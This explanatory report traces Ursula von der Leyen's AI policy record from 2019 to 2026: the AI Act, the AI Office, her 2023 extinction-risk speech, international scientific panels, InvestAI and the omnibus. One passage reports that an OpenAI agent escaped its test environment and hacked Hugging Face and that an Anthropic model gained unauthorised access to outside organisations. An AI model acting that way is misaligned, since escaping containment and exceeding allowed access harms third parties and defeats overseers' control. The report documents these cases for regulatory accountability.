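# Ursula von der Leyen's record on artificial intelligence, 2019 to 2026

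## How did von der Leyen's 2019 promise become the AI Act and the AI Office?

Ursula von der Leyen has been President of the European Commission since 1 December 2019. She was Germany's defence minister when EU leaders nominated her in July 2019. *Europe's Choice* (von der Leyen, 2024) set out her plans for a second term, and the European Parliament re-elected her in July 2024. During her presidency, the EU passed the AI Act, the first broad law on artificial intelligence in any major jurisdiction, and the Commission created the European AI Office to supervise the companies that build the most capable models.

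The Commission is the EU's executive, and nearly every EU law begins as a Commission proposal. Its President sets the political priorities, decides which commissioner gets which subject, and can make a commissioner resign, but she cannot pass a law. Proposals go to the Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect directly, and to the Council, where ministers of the 27 governments vote. Both can rewrite a proposal, and both must agree before it becomes law. Even inside the Commission she has only one of 27 votes, because the commissioners adopt proposals together. Others also shape her priorities. EUbusiness notes that her first programme drew on talks with the Parliament's political groups and on an agenda that the national leaders had already written. All this makes her own part in the AI Act hard to identify.

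### The hundred-day promise

In the summer of 2019, when she needed the Parliament's votes, von der Leyen promised in *A Union that strives for more* (2019) to "put forward legislation for a coordinated European approach" to AI's "human and ethical implications" within her first 100 days in office. She set the same deadline for proposals on climate, minimum wages and pay transparency. She also promised to prioritise AI in the EU's long-term budget and in partnerships with private firms.

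The European Parliament elected von der Leyen on 16 July 2019 with 383 votes, nine more than she needed. Six days later, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, published a comment, *Von der Leyen* (2019), that called the AI pledge the most pressing item in her digital programme. EDRi doubted that she could keep it, because it did not see how the Commission could prepare a text, consult the public and then clear the draft with its own departments within 100 days and still produce a worthwhile law.

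By the autumn there were also doubts about the initiative's substance. *‘von der Leyen’ Commission's major projects*, published by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, reported rumours that it would be "relatively hollow". The agency had seen an internal document that focused on research money, infrastructure and the ethical principles of an existing expert group, and mentioned liability, opaque algorithms and facial recognition only vaguely.

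The wording of the promise was already weakening too. At her confirmation hearing in the Parliament in October, Margrethe Vestager, the Danish politician whom von der Leyen had picked to coordinate digital policy, promised "proposals" for a European approach within 100 days, according to the Atlantic Council's *Von der Leyen, new Commission take aim at AI legislation*. Digital Watch's *Vestager promises EU ethical rules for AI* adds that she meant to consult businesses and avoid over-regulating. Von der Leyen kept to the larger ambition. Hellard's *European Commission's new president pledges action on AI* reports that she told the Parliament, before it voted on her full team of commissioners, that the EU had set a pattern for the world with its data protection law, the GDPR, and had to do the same for AI. Hellard also quotes a technology lawyer, John Buyers, who doubted that one overarching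 law could cover such different sectors.

### From White Paper to draft law

The new Commission took office on 1 December 2019 (EU Reporter, *A Union that strives for more*), so its hundredth day was 9 March 2020. On 19 February, the Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation document with no legal force. It concluded only that a new law specifically on AI "may be needed". Its first page credited von der Leyen's guidelines with announcing "a coordinated European approach", but omitted the word "legislation", which the guidelines had used.

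She had therefore met the deadline, but not with what she had promised. The draft law came on 21 April 2021, more than thirteen months late. EDRi had been right about the timing, and it is hard to see the delay as a loss, since finishing the text by March 2020 would have meant skipping the consultation. The consultation ran until 14 June 2020 after being extended, as IIEA's *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* mentions.

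The White Paper's central idea was that legal duties should grow with the harm a use of AI can do. The Commission proposed that an application should count as "high-risk" only if it operated in a sector where serious risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use was also dangerous. A fault in a hospital's appointment system, for example, would not normally justify legislation. Recruitment and remote biometric identification (picking people out at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) would be high-risk whatever the sector. The Commission envisaged requirements for high-risk applications on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight. Other applications would stay under existing law.

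Critics found gaps in this. IIEA, a Dublin think tank, objected that the Commission offered no way to judge systems used where some harm to people may be unavoidable, such as in self-driving cars or emergency medicine. IIEA argued that without one, those sectors might be slow to adopt AI that was safer than the humans it replaced. The law firm CMS noted in *High-risk AI* that the published version left out a leaked draft's treatment of surveillance technology.

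The draft law kept the idea but replaced the two-part test with a list of high-risk uses in an annex, among them exam scoring, recruitment, credit checks, border control and work in the courts. It also treated AI safety components as high-risk in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices. It kept nearly all the planned requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission added bans, which it had not proposed in 2020, on practices such as social scoring by public authorities and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to manipulate them. It also created a light duty, below the high-risk tier, to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most AI fell into none of these groups and faced no new duties.

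The proposal existed largely because of von der Leyen, but others designed it. In the memorandum attached to the draft, the Commission cited her 2019 commitment as a reason for it, this time with the word "legislation" restored. The Parliament had also asked for an AI law, in resolutions of October 2020. Her 2019 guidelines contain nothing about risk tiers, lists of uses or bans. Officials under Vestager and Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, worked those out, and the two commissioners presented the draft.

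### What Parliament and the governments changed

A weak point of the draft was its reliance on intended purpose. A recruitment tool is high-risk because somebody means it for recruitment. But a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can write a poem, screen job applicants or produce computer code, and its developer need not intend any of these in particular. Such models were far from the Commission's thinking in 2020, when the White Paper took for granted that humans "determine and programme the goals" of an AI system.

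The governments moved first, adopting a common position in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. It brought general-purpose systems into the text but left most of the detail for later. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and voted for direct duties on the developers of what it called foundation models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy objected, preferring codes of conduct to binding rules on the models themselves. The Commission acted as adviser and broker throughout. *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026), from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, describes how the centre's scientists helped policymakers define terms such as "general-purpose AI" and "generative AI" during the talks.

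The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission prepares to establish future ‘European Artificial Intelligence Office’* (2024). They agreed on two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce larger-scale dangers. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists these dangers as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

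These are the rules that affect frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, and they have the weakest link to the 2019 promise of any part of the Act. Neither von der Leyen's guidelines nor the Commission's draft contained them. The Parliament and the governments added them in response to a product that nobody in Brussels had planned for.

Formal approval took another five months. The member states backed the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, after "months of fierce negotiations" (Munch, 2024, *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*). The Parliament passed it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, five years after the pledge, but its duties start in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose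 models from August 2025. A later package of amendments, the AI omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules, which were central to the 2021 draft, to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Three commissioners

Von der Leyen's most direct influence on this process was through her choice of who did the work, which she divided in her first term. Vestager was Executive Vice-President for "A Europe Fit for the Digital Age" from December 2019 to November 2024, and von der Leyen instructed her in writing to coordinate the 100-day work on AI. Vestager also ran competition policy and had her own department for it, but she did not control the officials who drafted the AI Act.

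Those officials worked in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), which answered to Breton. He was a former French finance minister and technology executive who got the job because the Parliament had rejected France's first nominee, Sylvie Goulard. He became internal market commissioner in December 2019 and oversaw the department during the drafting and negotiation of the AI Act and the founding of the AI Office.

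Breton resigned on 16 September 2024, six weeks after the Act entered into force. France had already nominated him for a second term. According to his resignation letter, von der Leyen had privately asked France, for personal reasons, to withdraw his name and had offered it a more influential portfolio in return. France then nominated Stéphane Séjourné, who became an executive vice-president responsible for industry and the internal market.

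Von der Leyen then split up Breton's old post and combined its digital half with Vestager's former coordinating role. Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative and former member of the European Parliament, has been Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, Security and Democracy since 1 December 2024. She coordinates technology policy and directs DG CONNECT, so it is clearer who is responsible for AI than it was in the first term. But the AI Act was already law when she took office, and her job has been to apply it and, through the omnibus, to loosen it.

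### The AI Office

The Commission's 2021 draft contained no AI Office. It provided for a board of national authorities and left most enforcement to the member states. *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a blog's summary of a report by the news outlet Euractiv, says that the idea of a central office came from the Parliament and that negotiators then reduced it from something like an agency to a part of the Commission. The Parliament's position of June 2023 supports this account, since it called for an independent AI Office. Von der Leyen had taken up the idea by November 2023, when she spoke in favour of it at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety.

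The Commission created the AI Office before the AI Act was adopted. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, which Breton signed, took effect on 21 February, three weeks before the Parliament voted on the Act. The stated reason was an urgent need to prepare for enforcement. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* had reported that the Office's autonomy was still under discussion, and the decision gave it little. The Office belongs to DG CONNECT, follows that department's annual plan and started with staff the department already had or could redeploy. According to a footnote in the decision, it is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's financial rules.

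The AI Office must develop ways to test general-purpose models, watch for unforeseen risks and investigate breaches. It must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and help make the EU more competitive. Combining regulation and promotion is not unusual in Brussels, but it lets a commissioner shift the balance between them without changing the law.

For two years the Office had little power to enforce the rules. Its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Euronews (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, said the change made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". The Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), and order corrective measures (Article 93), while Article 101 provides for fines, as the journalist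 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. In law these powers belong to the Commission, and the Office exercises them on its behalf. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act, and many were not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact.

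Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit, which does the testing, at 36. That is a small group to examine the products of the world's largest AI developers. For the Office as a whole, the Commission had announced more than 140 people in 2024.

The Office used its powers within the month, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, drawing on experience as a representative of GPAI providers. Virkkunen described the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and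 how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, followed by a fine.

Two incidents in the summer made the security questions urgent. An agent built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A model from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post and called on the Office to be more active.

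On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' 14 October report *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen described these requests in much the same terms as those of August, so they may be the same letters with the addressees now public. On 16 November the Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). By early December there was no public sign of a fine, a compulsory model evaluation or a restriction on any model.

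*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. This is probably because the Act began as a product law. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and the OpenAI agent did its damage during an internal test.

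## What did she say about extinction risk in 2023, and what became of her global panel?

In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, the Commission President's yearly speech setting out her plans, von der Leyen read the Parliament a warning that AI could lead to human extinction. She gave the speech on 13 September, while the Parliament and the governments were still negotiating the AI Act. She first described AI's benefits for healthcare, productivity and the climate, then turned to its "very real threats". She said hundreds of developers and academics had recently warned that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

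The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, had published that one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories on the first day at more than 350. The Center explained in its *Statement on AI Risk* that it kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might help. To be acceptable to so many people, the statement had to leave a lot out, and it gave no probability, date or policy.

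Von der Leyen added little to it. She said that AI was moving "faster than even its developers anticipated", without citing evidence, and that there was a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. The warning was easy to miss. AFP's *EU chief wants global expert panel on AI* (2023) led with her proposal for a panel and replaced the words about extinction with an ellipsis when quoting the warning.

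Her response to these threats was a "new global framework for AI" with three pillars: guardrails, governance and guiding innovation.

By guardrails she meant the AI Act. She urged the Parliament and the Council to adopt it as soon as possible. A round of talks was to follow on 2 October, according to Mangin's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative to open up EU high-performance computing to AI companies*. She also told them that she had committed in 2019 to "setting out a legislative approach" within 100 days, a softer commitment than the legislation she had promised.

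On governance, she wanted a single system of supervision in Europe and a global panel of experts. On innovation, she offered start-ups time on European supercomputers. She also asked AI companies to follow the Act's principles voluntarily until it took effect, which AFP expected in 2026 at the earliest, noting that seven large companies in the United States had already accepted voluntary rules. These measures were meant to lead to minimum global standards.

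None of these measures was aimed at preventing extinction. The Commission had designed the AI Act for products such as recruitment software and credit checks. In her speech, she did not mention the duties that the Parliament had added in June for developers of the most capable models.

### A panel like the IPCC

She had raised the idea of a panel three days earlier, at the G20 summit in New Delhi. In her *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), she called for "a similar body to the IPCC for climate" that would also reach out to entrepreneurs and innovators, and said the effort would eventually have to include the wider United Nations. (She also said the EU had presented the first AI law in 2020, but that was the year of the White Paper, not the draft law.) According to Bloomberg's *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight* (2023), the leaders'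 final communiqué promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. Bloomberg reported no commitment to a panel.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are 195 governments, does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its reports by assessing published studies, and thousands of other experts review the drafts. The IPCC (2024) requires authors to use defined terms for how certain each finding is, and its reports discuss policy options without recommending any. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the reports get their political weight from government representatives approving the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it harder for a government to dispute the findings later, but it also slows the IPCC, whose full cycle typically takes five to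 seven years. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

Von der Leyen wanted her panel to supply "the latest science to policymakers", as the IPCC does. She did not mention the IPCC's line-by-line approval, which would have fitted badly with the "fast and globally coordinated response" she hoped the panel would make possible. The larger difference was that she wanted companies, which are not members of the IPCC, "around the table" with scientists and independent experts.

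There is a reasonable case for involving the companies. Pouget and colleagues point out that much of the latest information on what advanced models can do and how people use them belongs to the companies. A panel that read only published research would be out of date. But Pouget and colleagues also warn that conflicts of interest and competition could affect what companies choose to share. Companies can also provide data without helping to write the conclusions, and von der Leyen did not explain why they needed to be on the panel.

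Pouget and colleagues trace the wish for a shared scientific view of AI risk back to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that Canada and France announced in 2018 and that started work in 2020. Six weeks after her speech, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) suggested another body inspired by the IPCC. Its authors included Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the company Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Their panel would deal only with safety and security, protect companies' intellectual property and have no regulatory power. It would also be "independent of opinion and commercial bias", so on paper these industry figures were more careful about independence than she had been.

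### Bletchley Park

On 2 November 2023, von der Leyen spoke at the AI Safety Summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park. Her *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (2023) did not mention extinction. She said she did not know how soon machines might be able to reason: "Some say they will exist in 5 years, some say not."

Von der Leyen drew lessons from older technologies. She argued that the history of the atomic bomb showed that scientists must be independent and free to point out dangers. She said aviation had become safe because the industry investigates every error and publishes the results, and that in cybersecurity, organisations that share warnings quickly can stop an attack from spreading.

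She now referred to the panel in the past tense ("At that time, I thought about something like the IPCC") and said that the debate since then had made it clearer what was needed. She proposed four steps:

- Independent scientists should have public funding and access to the best supercomputers, so that they can evaluate AI systems themselves.
- Countries should agree on procedures and standards for testing safety.
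- Developers should report every significant incident caused by errors or misuse, and somebody should follow it up.
- An international system should circulate alerts from "trusted flaggers", a term EU law uses for organisations whose reports of illegal content online platforms must handle first.

This plan was more practical than September's because the scientists would test the systems, whereas a panel like the IPCC can only summarise others' findings. She also no longer asked for companies to sit among the scientists, though companies did join a separate session on testing that day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, alongside the EU and ten national governments.

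Von der Leyen also told the summit that a developer's responsibility should grow with the capability and risks of its model, and that governments needed binding rules and powers to intervene as a "backstop to self regulation". In the EU, she wanted the planned AI Office to oversee the most advanced models and enforce the rules on them in all 27 member states. It could also help develop standards and tests, add its own investigations to those of the companies, and act on alerts. It would cooperate with the new British and American AI safety institutes.

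Much of this is now EU law. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office. Brando Benifei's complaint about the OpenAI incident suggests that reporting was still weak in 2026.

### Welcome, and the charge of capture

Groups that campaign on AI safety were pleased with the September speech. The Future of Life Institute had organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, it presented her words as part of a "greater shift" in the debate and a sign of growing urgency among lawmakers. The Campaign for AI Safety called the speech one sign of "a profound shift in AI policy in just six months", but in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* it added that no law then under discussion would prevent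 or delay superintelligent AI. That was true of the AI Act, which set no limit on how capable a model could become, even with the Parliament's additions.

Other critics thought she should not have mentioned extinction at all. Daniela Tafani posted the AI passage to an Italian mailing list as a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Her post, *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, contains little more than that verdict and the text of the speech.

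Kayser-Bril (2026) made the argument at length in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe because it makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only they can handle their creations. Kayser-Bril's evidence against von der Leyen is that the Commission had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks in 2021, that she repeated the industry's warning in 2023 and praised voluntary rules seconds later, and that "a few months later, she pushed for watering down much of the AI Act".

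The last point would be the most damaging, but Kayser-Bril gives no evidence for it, and it does not fit the events of those months. Von der Leyen told the Parliament to pass the Act quickly, and at Bletchley she called for binding rules and an office to enforce them. It was France, Germany and Italy that resisted binding duties for general-purpose models. The Commission did not propose to loosen the Act until two years later. She wanted voluntary commitments from companies in Europe to cover the time before the law applied. Kayser-Bril is also wrong that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the extinction statement. They signed it, along with hundreds of academics.

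Present harms did not drop out of the law either. The list of high-risk uses was still in the Act after the talks.

The panel is better evidence for the critics, though Kayser-Bril does not mention it. Von der Leyen was offering AI companies a place on a body that would tell governments how dangerous AI was. She was also in contact with the companies' leaders, and Altman was due to meet her the week the statement came out, as Curzon noted in *Digital Leaders Urge Action Against "Risk of Extinction From AI"*. A meeting does not show that he changed her mind. But people who took extinction risk seriously also worried about industry influence, and the Future of Life Institute warned the organisers of the Bletchley summit against "letting tech companies write the legislation".

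Her vice-president, Margrethe Vestager, had different priorities. In Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer* (2024), Vestager argued for dealing with "individual existential threats first", apparently meaning AI's harm to particular people, and said this would make threats to humanity easier to deal with later.

### The two bodies that followed

Two international scientific bodies on AI now exist, and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, has a leading role in both.

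The countries at Bletchley agreed to a report on AI's capabilities and risks, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it. It became the International AI Safety Report, published as an interim version in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second on 3 February 2026. Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, calls it "inspired by" the IPCC. It summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

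More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these experts had full discretion over the content, while 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated an adviser. Governments do not approve the text line by line, which helps to explain how the team can publish every year. People from industry were among the senior advisers to the interim version, but companies had a smaller role than von der Leyen had suggested. She had also asked for a body that would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, but the report concentrates on risks. Pouget and colleagues record that Ireland's representative found the interim version's tone "excessively negative".

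The second body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is closer to her proposal. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August 2025, requires it to report every year on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts" without prescribing policy. Its 40 members serve for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Companies have no seats, and members from the private sector sit in a personal capacity. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel may not consider military AI, although von der Leyen had stressed that the technology had both civilian and military uses.

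United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) observes that people often compare this panel to the IPCC. But the panel lacks the IPCC's main political mechanism, because governments appointed its members but have no say over the text. Pouget and colleagues had recommended that governments help write the UN's report, so that they would accept its findings, while a separate group of scientists assessed advanced AI.

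The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the panel's appointments were approved by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's alleged links to state institutions, including a large bank. The EU supported the panel and asked the panelists to protect their independence.

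In March, the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a full one is due in 2027. According to the United Nations (2026), the preliminary report's main finding was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Bengio went further in his own comment, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it improves. His comment gives some support to von der Leyen's decision to take the warning seriously in 2023, but it includes no estimate of how likely extinction is.

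Neither body credits her. Bengio traces the safety report to the Bletchley summit. The United Nations' *FAQ* traces the UN panel to the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024, and to an advisory body that the Secretary-General convened in 2023. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation. Von der Leyen was an early and prominent supporter of an idea that others also had, and the EU backed both projects, but there is no evidence that either exists because of her. When she spoke about AI at the G20 again in November 2025, she presented another plan with three pillars, the first of which was now investment, according to her *Statement by President von der Leyen at the G20 Summit, Session III*.

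## Why did she turn towards investment and lighter rules in 2025?

Von der Leyen was already supporting AI companies with public money before 2025. In the 2023 speech in which she read out the extinction warning, she offered start-ups time on European supercomputers. In January 2024 the Commission expanded that offer into "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that are equipped for AI and help smaller companies use them. In 2025 she announced much larger sums. She had promoted the AI Act throughout her first term, but now she promised to make it easier for companies.

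Both changes followed the advice of Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank. She had announced in the same 2023 speech that he would report on Europe's competitiveness. In September 2024 he concluded that the EU needed an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year across the whole economy, and that complex, overlapping digital rules, including the AI Act, were holding back its technology companies.

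American pressure also contributed. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States. Three weeks later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice-President J.D. Vance warned the EU against "excessive" regulation of American industry shortly before von der Leyen spoke, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative*. But this pressure explains only part of the turn, since Draghi had published his report two months before Donald Trump's election, and in her July 2024 programme von der Leyen had promised AI factories within 100 days.

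### What was in the €200 billion

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), given on 11 February, von der Leyen rejected the idea that Europe was late and said the race was "far from over". She then launched InvestAI, which was to "mobilise" €200 billion. In EU announcements, that word usually means that a small share of public money is supposed to attract the rest. Here, the European AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors, had pledged €150 billion, and von der Leyen said the EU could "top up" this sum by €50 billion.

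International investors such as Blackstone and KKR made the private pledge, which ran over five years, as Warso (2026) explains in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*. Warso, research director at the digital policy group Open Future, asks whether much of this capital would have come anyway. Her figures suggest it could have. The pledge averages €30 billion a year, while the OECD estimated total AI investment in the EU at about €257 billion in 2023 alone. Investors could therefore keep their promise without investing more than they already did.

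The public money was not new either, at least at first. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) listed existing programmes as the source of initial funding, including Digital Europe and the research programme Horizon Europe. Member states could add money from their regional development funds. Warso calls this repackaging, but points out that the Commission had little choice, because the EU's seven-year budget was already fixed and the Commission cannot create new money on its own. It was unclear how much of the €50 billion was supposed to come from national governments.

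Outsiders have trouble checking such totals. AI rarely has its own line in the EU budget, and the Commission rejected a recommendation from the EU's auditors in 2024 to label AI spending consistently across programmes, as EDRi notes in *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?*

Von der Leyen also overstated progress on the AI factories. She told the summit that "we have set up a record of 12 AI factories" and that the €10 billion behind them was "not a promise". On the same day, the Commission said it had named seven and would name five more soon. The number had grown to 19 by July 2026.

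The most concrete part of InvestAI was a €20 billion fund for four AI gigafactories. Each would have around 100,000 advanced AI chips, about four times as many as an AI factory, and would specialise in training the largest models. Von der Leyen compared them to CERN, the particle physics laboratory where researchers from many countries share one very expensive machine. The EU would use its budget to reduce the risk for other investors, by giving grants and taking shares in the projects.

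### Seven gigafactories on paper

The competition to build the gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026, almost eighteen months after the speech. That spring, Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reported that the Commission had delayed it twice.

By then the plan had grown. EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, invited bids for up to seven gigafactories in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Four would have at least 75,000 chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips, compared with about 400,000 in the original plan. The Commission offered €10 billion of public money and hoped for €20 billion from private investors, ABC News reported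 in *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states had agreed to take part in the joint purchase.

Only a small part of the €10 billion was certain. A January 2026 regulation allowed the EU to contribute up to €4.12 billion from three existing programmes (Open Future, *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?*). The call committed €1 billion from the current budget, which the participating states must at least match. Another €4 billion of EU money depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the governments have not agreed. The firm EU commitment is a twentieth of the €20 billion fund announced in Paris, although that fund was always meant to include other investors' money.

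The form of support had also changed. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and the states promise to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running, rather than paying towards its construction. The EU's purchases can be worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the states must buy at least as much. For equipment costing €3 billion, the EU could commit up to €510 million. The companies must raise the money to build, but they can show lenders that part of their income is guaranteed. This arrangement protects taxpayers if a project fails before it opens, and leaves the companies to find other customers for most of the capacity.

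It is unclear who those customers will be. Open Future points out that the call allows large foreign cloud companies to be major customers, and that their services may fall outside the gigafactory's sovereignty conditions. Yet the Commission wants gigafactories partly to reduce Europe's dependence on those companies. In a report to the Parliament in June 2026, it listed the EU's five largest cloud providers, all American. Critics quoted by Techzine doubted that European companies needed so much computing power. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that European industry wanted "sovereign compute", meaning computing under European law that no foreign government can interfere with.

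In September 2025, von der Leyen called the private sector's response to the AI gigafactory plan "overwhelming". She had some basis for this. An informal survey that year had drawn 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. But on 22 October 2026, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026) reported that the deadline for binding bids had moved from 12 November to 3 December because nobody had bid. This is not strong evidence of failure, since consortia often submit large bids at the last moment. In November, Nokia, Telia and three other companies announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

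The governments were causing delay too. On 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the call's two lots to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). It had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected their gigafactories to start operating within 18 months. Even if the selection is not delayed, the first gigafactories may not open until 2028.

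Most of the public money is held up by a budget dispute that von der Leyen cannot settle. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of €2 trillion for 2028–2034, up from €1.21 trillion. It included a competitiveness fund of about €410 billion, of which €54.8 billion was for digital technology, according to Euronews (2025). All 27 governments must agree to the budget, and the Parliament must consent. Stanciuc (2026) blamed the governments' fight over competitiveness spending for delaying the gigafactories in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*. Plans for European AI chips had run into the same problem, according to *Плани ЄС щодо ШІ-чіпів та Арктики паралізував бюджетний глухий кут*, УНН's Ukrainian summary of a Politico report.

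### The AI omnibus

In the Paris speech, von der Leyen defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules in place of 27, then added: "we have to cut red tape. And we will." The Commission acted on this by proposing the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025.

The main change was to the duties for high-risk AI. The Commission wanted these duties to start only when technical standards were ready to show companies how to comply, with final deadlines in case the standards never came. The Parliament and the Council preferred certainty, so in the deal they reached in May 2026 they dropped the link to standards and turned the final deadlines into fixed dates.

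| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and exam scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products already under EU safety law, such as toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |

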